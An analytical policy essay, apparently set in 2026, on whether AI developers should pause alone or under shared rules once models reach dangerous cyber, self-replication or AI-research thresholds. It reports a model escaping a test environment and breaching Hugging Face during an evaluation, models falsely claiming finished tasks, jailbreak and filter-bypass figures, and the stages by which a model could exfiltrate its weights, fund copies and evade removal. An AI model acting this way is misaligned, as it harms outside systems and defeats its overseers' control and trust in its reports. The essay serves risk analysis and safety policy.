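Offensive cyber ability is skill at finding flaws in software and using them to break into computers. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated its model Astra Critical for this ability. Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and the company had not given that rating to a model in any field before. Two days later it released Astra with restrictions. A complete halt may not be the safest response when a model crosses a threshold for this ability.

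Offensive cyber ability creates a risk of misuse by customers and of accidents in which a model attacks outside systems while its developer trains or tests it. A developer that pauses alone prevents its own accidents but only postpones the misuse.

### How Astra reached the Critical level

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical cyber level if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity level in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Zero-days are flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. A model also reaches this level if it can carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal.

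In early August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It then collected more evidence. On ExploitBench, which gives a model a known flaw and asks it to build a working attack, Astra scored 100%. But Astra might have seen some of those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built its own version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All were in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome. On this version, Astra ran its own code much more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two zero-days.

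Experts also tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. It built an attack that began when the browser opened a web page, escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

These results are alarming. But they come from very few programs, and the condition on zero-days requires success against "many" critical systems. OpenAI does not explain how it got from its published examples to that broader claim. If it overestimated Astra, the main consequence was stricter safeguards than the model needed.

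### Release with restrictions

OpenAI could release Astra because its framework permits release at the Critical level with adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. OpenAI planned to extend access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities from a small initial group of testers to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

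The safeguards can also disrupt ordinary customers' work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that they might block legitimate work as a suspected attack, even if the work had nothing to do with security.

When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attackers could keep trying and every attempt were independent, 20 attempts would get past Astra's refusals at least once about 83% of the time (1 − 0.915²⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also has filters outside the model and stricter rules for accounts it considers risky. Its overall protection should therefore be better than the refusal rate alone suggests.

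Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested how much difference such filters make in a trial where Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten multi-stage attacks.

| Level of access | Attempts the filters blocked | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Verified defenders | 46 | 4 |
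| Verified teams that stage authorised attacks | 0 | 34 |

The model could carry out most of these attacks, but the filters kept ordinary customers from using that ability. The trial doesn't settle how well the filters would work against someone who disguises a request or steals a verified customer's account.

### Attacks during a developer's own tests

Checking customers' identities doesn't stop a model from attacking outsiders during a test. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during OpenAI's own cyber evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. The company believes the safeguards it was using for customers at the time would have prevented the break-in.

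Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not rated any earlier model Critical, so a rule that halted work only at that rating would not have prevented the break-in. The danger depends on a model's skill, but also on how well its developer contains it and whether it stays within its assigned task. A developer may therefore need to stop testing long before it declares that a model has crossed the Critical threshold.

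The developer has no reason to wait for its rivals to pause too, and it does not need to halt all its training, provided it can isolate the dangerous work.

### Giving defenders a head start

Unlike most dangers, a software flaw can be eliminated. Once a program's makers write a patch and users install it, even a much better model cannot exploit that flaw. Models that are good at attacking software can therefore help defenders, as long as defenders get them first.

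Anthropic tried this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It gave access only to selected partners through Project Glasswing, which let them search their own systems for flaws. Help Net Security reports that by July the partners had used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified flaws. Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software between April and October. About a quarter of the total were rated high or critical severity.

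If Anthropic had locked the model away, defenders would have had to find those flaws some other way, and attackers might have found some first. To illustrate what a halt could waste, using invented numbers, suppose A's model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and its maintainers can fix 150 a month. Five months later, B publishes an open-weight model that can find 80% of the flaws that remain. Suppose also that nobody finds any of the 1,000 flaws without one of the two models.

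| Response | Flaws fixed before B's model appears | Flaws B's model can find |
|---|---|---|
| A locks its model away | 0 | 800 |
| A gives its model to defenders | 750 | 200 |
| A gives its model to defenders, and B waits two more months | 1,000 | 0 |

If A locks its model away, attackers have four times as many flaws to exploit as they would if A shared the model with defenders. But A can't get the best result alone, because that also requires B to wait.

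The benefit depends on how quickly people repair software. In October, Anthropic (2026) announced its Cyber Mission, a wider effort to help defenders, and acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Flaws had become easier to find than ever, but finding them does not protect anyone until maintainers fix them and users install the fixes.

OpenAI's next cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, shows how quickly the lists can grow. OpenAI also rated this model Critical, and released it in November to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, considered highly severe. It also helped build working attacks on 948 flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown.

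Reports differ on how many of these flaws maintainers have repaired. CNA says Mozilla had begun releasing fixes, while The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) cites a report that the owners had patched everything. The Linux search cost $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 per flaw. That is cheap for defenders, but a well-funded attacker with a similar model could also afford the same search.

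### How long the head start lasts

Another developer soon reached this level of ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also a closed model, made a similarly large jump in April, according to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated network attacks from start to finish. A complete halt at Anthropic would have kept such ability out of the world for a few weeks at most, although OpenAI could still restrict who used its model.

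Open-weight models are a greater worry because their developers cannot restrict access after publication. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two leading Chinese open-weight models with older Claude models on 70 narrow tasks and on simulated networks. The tasks ranged from work for technically minded beginners to problems that usually require ten years' experience. In one network, "The Last Ones", a model has to complete a 32-step attack across about 20 computers. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

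| Open-weight model | Narrow tasks | "The Last Ones" | Approximate cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Opus 4.5, released nearly 7 months earlier | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Worse than Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier | $1.19 |

The same run cost about $85 with either Opus model. On average, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled.

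From these results, AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the simulated attack, V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was itself behind the frontier, so it probably trailed by more than seven months on long attacks.

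The simulated networks had no active defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. A model that succeeds there might still fail against a well-guarded company. But AISI did little to draw the best performance out of the open models, so it probably slightly underestimated them. The open models' safeguards were hardly an obstacle. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got around this by asking again.

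If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an equally capable open-weight model would have appeared between August and November 2026. AISI warns against assuming this, because its results do not show whether open models will match the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Another test that July suggests the gap may have been wider at the frontier. AISI and its American counterpart assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, partly by testing whether it could build attacks from known flaws (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3's overall score was 32.2%, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Kimi K3 was clearly well behind, though nobody can convert the difference in scores directly into months.

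### The case for common rules

A restricted release protects people only until someone offers the same ability without safeguards. Attackers can then use B's model against every flaw that hasn't been fixed, without having to trick A's filters.

Anthropic has already changed its disclosure policy because it expects other models to find the same flaws sooner. From January 2027, it will publicly disclose serious flaws 30 days after reporting them to a program's maintainers, instead of 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). The company says its old policy assumed that two people were unlikely to find the same flaw independently, and that this is no longer true.

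A shorter deadline gives maintainers a reason to work faster, but it risks telling attackers about a flaw before a patch exists. Anthropic was still holding back some serious reports that had passed the old 90-day limit. Maintainers who couldn't fix a flaw in 90 days may not be able to fix one in 30, even though Anthropic tries to include a patch or a temporary fix with each report.

A wave of disclosures in October became known as "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described it as the point when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. He also took reports of overworked security teams as a sign the system was working. Both could be true, because defenders who find more flaws with AI will disclose more of them, and attackers can study those disclosures before everyone has installed the patches.

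Restrictions can also put defenders at a disadvantage if rival developers don't adopt them. The Vanguard USA cites complaints from security researchers that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse equipped than attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. If they are right, A's restrictions slow some of the people it wants to help, while attackers use another model.

Moonshot provides some evidence that an open-weight developer will limit itself voluntarily. The company removed cyber-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own cyber test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Kimi K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, and nobody outside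 Moonshot has confirmed the figures.

Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That limit rises whenever another developer advances the frontier. If OpenAI releases a stronger cyber model, Moonshot can publish a stronger one too and still meet that aim. Holding back might therefore keep Moonshot's limit lower, which gives the leading developer a reason for restraint that the example of the 1,000 flaws leaves out.

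A common rule could do better by setting a fixed limit, or by requiring developers to wait before publishing the weights of models with a given level of cyber ability. The wait would give defenders time to use the most capable closed models. Developers could keep training during the wait, but they would have to contain their own models.

The rule would have to let defenders keep using the model. If developers had applied Alaga and Schuett's scheme literally to Mythos Preview, Anthropic would have had to isolate the model, and Glasswing's partners might not have been able to use it. For cyber ability, a field-wide halt that included defenders could leave unfixed the software flaws that make the next model dangerous.

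### Anthropic's missing cyber threshold

Developers would also have to agree on what triggers the rule. OpenAI has a Critical cyber level, but the table of thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no row for cyber ability. Its four rows cover known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

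The row on misaligned AI could cover some hacking by the model itself, if the model could use it for sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. It would not cover a customer who uses the model to attack a hospital. Anthropic says the policy focuses on the catastrophic risks it considers most important and leaves other harms to separate policies. Nothing in the policy's list of changes since February suggests that Anthropic removed a cyber row.

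Anthropic therefore restricted Mythos Preview's release without a cyber threshold that required it to do so. A company can act cautiously without a formal threshold, but its caution would not trigger a shared alarm that depends on thresholds. If every developer had agreed to stop whenever one of them crossed a threshold in its own framework, Astra's rating would have stopped Anthropic in September, but Mythos Preview's cyber ability would not have stopped OpenAI in April.

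### Biological and chemical weapons

Protecting a population from a new pathogen takes much longer than patching a browser. Early warning still helps, but people may have to wait while a vaccine or drug is developed, tested, manufactured and distributed.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a government office that would receive early reports of dangerous AI abilities and pass them to people who could respond. In an imagined cybersecurity case, the government and developers use the new ability to defend critical infrastructure. In an imagined biological case, a design tool gets better at designing pathogens, and the government tracks its progress while gradually developing countermeasures.

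The difference matters even if the lead is the same length. In the earlier example, A's five-month lead gave maintainers time to fix 750 flaws. If a biological countermeasure took two years, defenders would still need 19 more months when B's model appeared.

Some cyber defences are slow too. Anthropic expects repairs to take longer than its new 30-day deadline when they involve critical infrastructure or require changes to internet standards. A lead of 4 to 7 months may be long enough to patch a browser but too short to patch the equipment that controls a power grid.

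Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers helping people with basic scientific training make known weapons. The higher one covers helping to make new weapons that could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches the higher threshold if a well-funded team could use it instead of recruiting one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there are perhaps hundreds.

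By December 2025, frontier models could outperform people with doctorates at answering open-ended biology and chemistry questions and at writing and troubleshooting laboratory procedures, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. That is worrying, but it does not show that a beginner could make a weapon. An attacker would still need to obtain materials and do the physical work, which gives governments opportunities to intervene that they often lack in a cyberattack.

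Anthropic switched on its stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer confidently rule out that its newest model had crossed the lower threshold. It did not wait for its rivals to do the same, and it kept selling the model rather than pausing. Besides the filters, the safeguards included exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who found ways past the filters, and better security for the model's weights.

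The filters mattered most because Anthropic was mainly worried about large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the filters on almost any request, than through theft of the weights. The company has since automated its search for such jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* compares the automated search with the outside participants in its reward programmes, who tried to defeat its biological filters between April and September 2026. By its own assessment in October, Anthropic had met its goal of matching or exceeding what the participants could find together.

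Most customers don't need instructions for making a pathogen, so Anthropic would hinder legitimate users much less by blocking those instructions than by blocking all advanced cyber work.

The case for common rules is stronger for biological weapons than for most cyberattacks. A few months' delay can let defenders patch many software flaws, but it may do little to protect people from a new disease. If one developer then published a model that could help beginners make biological weapons, nobody could recall it, and the danger might last for years.

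If one developer alone stopped its models from giving biological assistance, attackers would lose one source of help but could still use every comparable model. In cybersecurity, pausing alone would stop the developer's own models from attacking outsiders during training and tests, and would prevent customers from misusing them. Rivals' models would remain in use and unpatched software would remain exposed, and defenders would have fewer tools if the pause also cut off their access.

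## Autonomous replication

Autonomous replication is a model's ability to copy itself, obtain resources and keep running without human help. A developer can switch off a dangerous model if it runs only on computers the developer controls. A pause would not stop copies running on machines the developer could not find, so it has to come before any copy escapes.

### From escape to survival

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from 2025, divides replication into four abilities. A model would have to get hold of its own weights, obtain money or computing power, set up working copies on new machines, and keep those copies running while people tried to remove them.

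In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment. Getting hold of its own weights is harder for a model. A model that reaches the internet from its developer's computers still stops when the developer shuts it down. To survive, it needs a copy of its weights elsewhere, so it would have to get past the security that protects them from theft. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) points out that this security also helps prevent a model from copying itself out.

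The copies would then need computers, which cost money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a position paper, argues that AI systems could soon be able to pay for their own operation. It points to people who already use agents such as OpenClaw to trade or do freelance work for profit. Those agents have owners who can switch them off, but an escaped model could try to earn money in the same ways.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a complete, working replica on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the model's weights, the software around them and the environment they run in. An agent that opens a second session with a company's hosted model has not replicated in this sense, because the company can still cut off both sessions.

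How much harm the copies could do depends partly on whether they multiply faster than people remove them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 copies earn enough to increase their number by 50% each month, and defenders then shut down a fixed share. If defenders remove 30%, the number grows by 5% a month (1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05) and reaches about 180 after a year. If they remove 40%, it shrinks by 10% a month and only about 28 are left. A modest improvement in how well the copies hide, or in how well defenders find them, could therefore determine whether the copies die out.

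### Tests of the separate skills

In the first round of RepliBench, AISI tested seven frontier models on 20 groups of tasks. For 15 of the groups, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This standard is generous, since a model that succeeded in only 7% of independent attempts would meet it. The models were good at renting computers but failed completely at the kind of identity check that financial services use. They also struggled to set up lasting copies and to get past realistic protections around model weights.

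AISI later tracked average success on 11 of the 20 groups. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two frontier models had passed 60% by summer 2025. The leading models did best at simplified tasks that involved obtaining money and computing power, and worst at copying themselves and keeping access to the new machines. AISI considered them unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row without being caught.

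A model can average 60% across stages and still be very weak at one of them. For example, success rates of 90%, 90%, 40% and 20% at four independent stages average 60%, but a model with those rates would have only about a 6.5% chance of completing all four. With ten independent attempts, it would have a 49% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, a developer that noticed a failed attempt would probably tighten its security, so later attempts should be harder.

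The tests could overestimate or underestimate a model's ability to replicate. They use simulated services, so a high score does not prove that a model could replicate in the real world. A low score may reflect reluctance rather than inability, because some models claimed to have finished tasks they had not started and others refused to continue after noticing the simulation. AISI also often cannot retrain models for its tests, so it may underestimate what a determined attacker could get them to do.

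Evidence published in 2026 is mixed. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concluded that AI systems could not yet combine the necessary abilities reliably for long enough to cause a loss of control. Its chart of replication skills covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which were no longer frontier models. In May, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reported a demonstration in which AI agents hacked into computers and copied themselves.

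Even so, an October review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative". It weighed two 2025 studies. Pan and colleagues tested models in a few integrated scenarios and provided weak evidence that they could replicate. Black and colleagues, who introduced RepliBench, tested models on many separate tasks and provided weak evidence that they could not. Neither study showed a model sustaining itself through a realistic series of obstacles.

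The review is right that nobody has shown this, but its conclusion may already be out of date. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites a METR estimate that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four months, which would be an eightfold increase in a year. Results from 2025 are therefore weak evidence of what a frontier model cannot do in late 2026.

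Whether a model would try to escape is a separate question. As of December 2025, AISI had seen no evidence of models replicating spontaneously. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* says frontier agents have attempted it in controlled tests, but that current systems may lack a lasting motivation to do so. That is only partly reassuring, because a person could set a model to copy itself.

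### How developers dropped the threshold

When METR reviewed developers' safety policies in August 2024, the policies set thresholds for dangers including autonomous replication, biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The largest developers have since stopped treating autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's 2023 policy automatically required a higher safety standard for a model that reached the replication threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced that threshold with a "checkpoint", which called for more tests and faster preparation of stronger safeguards. The company explained that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, but now believed that replication skills at the levels it had first considered did not require the higher standard. The July 2026 version of the policy has no threshold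 for replication.

Google made a similar change. In May 2024, the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* included a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run and sustain more copies of itself on rented hardware. If a model came close to the threshold before the safeguards were ready, Google would pause development or deployment, or take other steps such as more precise testing.

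The April 2026 version has no such threshold. The closest is a lower-tier level for stealth and situational awareness, which covers a model that understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight. A model reaches this level if Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control without further safeguards. Google must then judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model or using it internally in high-risk ways. To keep developing the model, Google only needs to consider its security adequate.

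In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* placed autonomous replication in a "Research Category", for abilities that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. OpenAI's instruction to halt development at the Critical level covers only tracked abilities, so it does not apply to autonomous replication. A separate OpenAI document comes closer to setting a threshold. One example in its highest tier for loss of control is a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity "against active countermeasures", but the company calls that tier exploratory.

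Mowshowitz objects to this approach in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, arguing that a developer is doomed if it defends only against moves it can describe in detail, especially when the danger is autonomous replication.

One reasonable defence of the change is that a model able to steal its own weights from a well-guarded company might cross OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold first, making a separate replication threshold redundant. That defence does not cover Anthropic, which has no cyber threshold. Anthropic's reason for its 2024 change also applied only to the levels of ability it had first considered, and it has not set a higher threshold since. Developers were weakening or removing these thresholds while AISI's test scores were rising. Under the current frameworks, a model could become able to replicate without triggering a pause by its developer or an alarm shared across the field.

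### What one developer can prevent

A model that escapes on its own resembles the training accident in the earlier examples. A developer that halts the dangerous work immediately removes its own share of the risk, whatever its rivals do.

A careful developer may contribute only a small share of the risk, however. Suppose A and B each have a 1% chance per year of letting a model escape, and C, which is less careful, has a 5% chance. The chance of at least one escape in a year is about 6.9%. If only A stops, it falls to just under 6%, but if only C stops, it falls to about 2%. One escape might be enough to cause lasting harm, and C's escaped model could attack A's customers as easily as C's own.

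If A reaches this ability six months before the others, pausing alone would remove nearly all the danger during those months. A's rivals could use the time to improve their own containment, but only if A told them what it had found.

A gains little by racing to build a model that can escape. Few customers would pay for that ability, and if a copy escaped, A would lose control of its most valuable property. But escaping takes the same skills that customers do want, such as writing software, managing servers and working for days without help. A could not stop improving those skills without risking its position at the frontier.

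A may not have to halt all training. It could halt only the work that gives a model a way to escape, such as training with live internet access or tasks that let the model reach its own weights. OpenAI already trains its frontier models without live internet access. These narrow restrictions would set A back far less than halting all training, but they work only if the model stays isolated. If a model became so good at escaping that A could not trust any of its barriers, A would have to stop running it altogether. That could set A back as much as any other open-ended pause.

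### A red line on self-copying

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists proposed common red lines for AI at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

An agreement on copying alone should be easier to reach than one that also covered improvement, because developers increasingly use models to help build their successors. Copying also looks easier to restrict than cyber ability, since defenders need models that can find software flaws but have no obvious need for a model that nobody can switch off. Governments that distrust each other would still share an interest in preventing such a model, because it could spread through any country's computers.

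The wording of a ban would be harder to settle. A ban on the ability to replicate could rule out many useful models, since renting a server and installing software are ordinary tasks. A ban on the act would be narrower, but it would have to allow for authorised copying, since companies routinely start more copies of a service when demand rises. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* uses a scaling task of this kind to test whether agents replicate. In another test, an automated process periodically shuts down services to reclaim computing power, which gives an agent a reason to make copies that would survive. A workable rule would have to permit copying that people had approved and prohibit copying meant to evade their control.

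Developers might also agree on the rule but not on the precautions. C doesn't want its model to escape, but it can save money by monitoring the model less closely. C alone would keep the savings, while all developers would bear the consequences of an escape. An agreement would therefore need to specify how developers isolate and monitor their models, and when they must stop running them. A promise never to let a model escape would add little, because no developer intends to allow one to.

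Some people might release a self-sustaining AI system for profit, as an experiment, or as a weapon. A red line would let governments punish them, but it would not stop someone who already had a capable model and did not expect to be caught.

For these reasons, it seems easier for developers to agree about replication than about most dangerous abilities, but mainly on the principle. Developers that have dropped the threshold from their own policies would still have to agree on the level of ability at which the precautions begin.

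### Stolen and published weights

A model does not need to escape if someone has already stolen or published its weights. It can skip the step that was difficult under realistic security in AISI's tests, and whoever runs it can also supply its first computers and money. Good containment at A, B and C would not prevent this.

In December 2025, AISI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four to eight months in general ability. The four-month estimate came from an index of standard tests. The eight-month estimate, which AISI treats as an upper bound, came from METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete. Since replication requires a long series of steps, the eight-month estimate may be the better guide to the gap in replication, which AISI did not measure.

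*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* warns that each generation of models brings self-replication closer to running on cheap, widely available hardware, where it would be much harder to contain. Even people with few resources may soon be able to release self-replicating agents, and by then a pause by a single frontier developer would come too late to stop them.

A red line would therefore have to cover publication as well as escape. Developers would test a model's replication skills before releasing its weights, and keep the weights private if they could not rule out a dangerous level of skill. Google's current framework would need a stricter rule, because it allows the company to accept weaker security if it judges that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks.

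Other organisations can also make it harder for an escaped model to survive, whoever built it. Banks can strengthen identity checks, and cloud providers can look for customers who may not be human. These defences take time to build, which is one reason for a leading developer to pause early and share what it has learned.

If A stopped alone and kept the weights secure, it would keep its own model from escaping. That might be enough for several months if A were ahead. Once others caught up, the danger would come from the least careful developer and from any capable model whose weights were already in circulation.

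## AI that speeds up AI research

The skills that would help a model escape are also useful for building the next model. Frontier developers want models with these skills and already use them for that work. If models did all of it, the result would be full recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this might make people more likely to lose control of AI.

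Faster research is dangerous only indirectly, because other abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic thinks automating AI research could make every other threat in its policy develop very quickly, so a developer might cross several thresholds in the time it had set aside for one.

### What counts as crossing

Anthropic first set a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and has revised it several times. Under the July 2026 version, a model can cross it in two ways.

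The first condition is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five.

The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its models improve at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI. The new rate must also be double the fastest rate Anthropic has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, explains a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to speed up further.

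In Anthropic's example of doubling the rate of progress, a developer in an ordinary year triples the computing power it uses for training and makes its methods three times as efficient, for a 9-fold gain. Doubling the rate means making two ordinary years of progress in one. Because the gains multiply, the result is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

If computing power still only triples, better methods have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain. That equals three ordinary years of improvement in methods (3 × 3 × 3), so research on methods has to go three times as fast for overall progress to double.

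The boost to researchers' labour would need to be even larger. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally to research on methods. On that assumption, tripling the pace with the same computing power takes about nine times as much labour. She raises her estimate to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, but stresses that the estimate is very uncertain.

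Under Anthropic's July revision, AI does not cross the threshold if it only prevents a slowdown. If good ideas became so scarce that the rate of progress would have halved without AI, but AI kept it steady, progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic excluded this case because progress might simply continue at the same rate. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, which it admits "has proven difficult to operationalize".

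The revision makes sense for that purpose, but under it a developer could come to depend on AI for half its progress without crossing the threshold. If the shortage of ideas then eased, the developer's pace could jump with little warning.

OpenAI set its Critical level for AI research at roughly five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. A developer that had doubled its pace could cross Anthropic's threshold and still be far below OpenAI's, so a shared alarm would require agreement on one number.

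### How much faster research has become

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimated share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate.

The same month, OpenAI announced that it had, by its own measurements, built an "automated research intern". It uses this term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

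Both measures describe how much work AI does, not how much faster the company advances. In the summer, Anthropic held that its mid-July models had not crossed the threshold, so it did not accept that AI had produced a sustained doubling in its pace of progress. METR later reviewed the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, concluded that the public version understated the acceleration already under way.

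The best evidence now comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR examined internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 people. It used Anthropic's own index, which combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Allowing for other uncertainties, METR would not be surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

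METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, but attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's rough estimate of AI's share, 80%. People still direct the research and use AI mainly as an assistant.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The company's fear of helping rivals is a problem for anyone seeking a joint pause, because the evidence most likely to persuade rivals to stop could also help them speed up.

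The estimate has other weaknesses. Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check, but research also involves choosing good questions and judging unclear results. Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal pace was a quarter faster than METR's baseline, the 1.9 would fall to about 1.5, well short of doubling.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's figure. METR gave the polls very little weight because staff had put little effort into their answers and because one person's speed-up does not mean the whole company speeds up by the same amount. In a review in May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, partly because the company had counted a missing answer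 as a "no".

Anthropic also reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that this implies researchers were more than twice as productive. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful because AI can easily produce long-winded code. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

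In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment, concluded from it that the company had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic based its own declaration that month on what it expected from future models, which the threshold's definition allows.

### What makes a lone halt so costly

The models behind most of the measured acceleration were never released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, known in METR's report as Models 2, 3 and 4. Withholding a model from customers does not stop this kind of acceleration. To stop it, the company would have to keep its own researchers from using the model, which would mean giving up the advantage that might keep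 it ahead.

Suppose developer A is four months ahead of developer B and stops all research into new capabilities for 90 days. If B continues at an ordinary pace, A's lead shrinks to about one month. If B also stops for those 90 days, A is still four months ahead when they resume.

The result changes if B has a model that speeds up its research. The table gives the lead in days of research at the pace before AI helped much.

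| B's pace | Research B completes in 90 days | If A waits alone | If both wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90 ordinary days | A is 30 days ahead | A is 120 days ahead |
| One-third faster | 120 ordinary days | They are level | A is 120 days ahead |
| Twice as fast | 180 ordinary days | A is 60 days behind | A is 120 days ahead |
| Three times as fast | 270 ordinary days | A is 150 days behind | A is 120 days ahead |

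METR's range for Anthropic is 1.3 to 3 times its old pace, which covers almost everything from the second row to the last. The range doesn't measure the company's actual lead, and nobody has shown that its closest rival works at a similar pace.

A also gives up the chance to extend its lead. If it had spent the 90 days using its new model to double its own pace while B worked at the ordinary one, its lead would have grown from 120 days to 210. Halting instead leaves it with a lead of 30 days, which is 180 fewer. Holding back any product means losing sales, but holding back a research model also slows work on the next model, which might have sped up work on the one after that.

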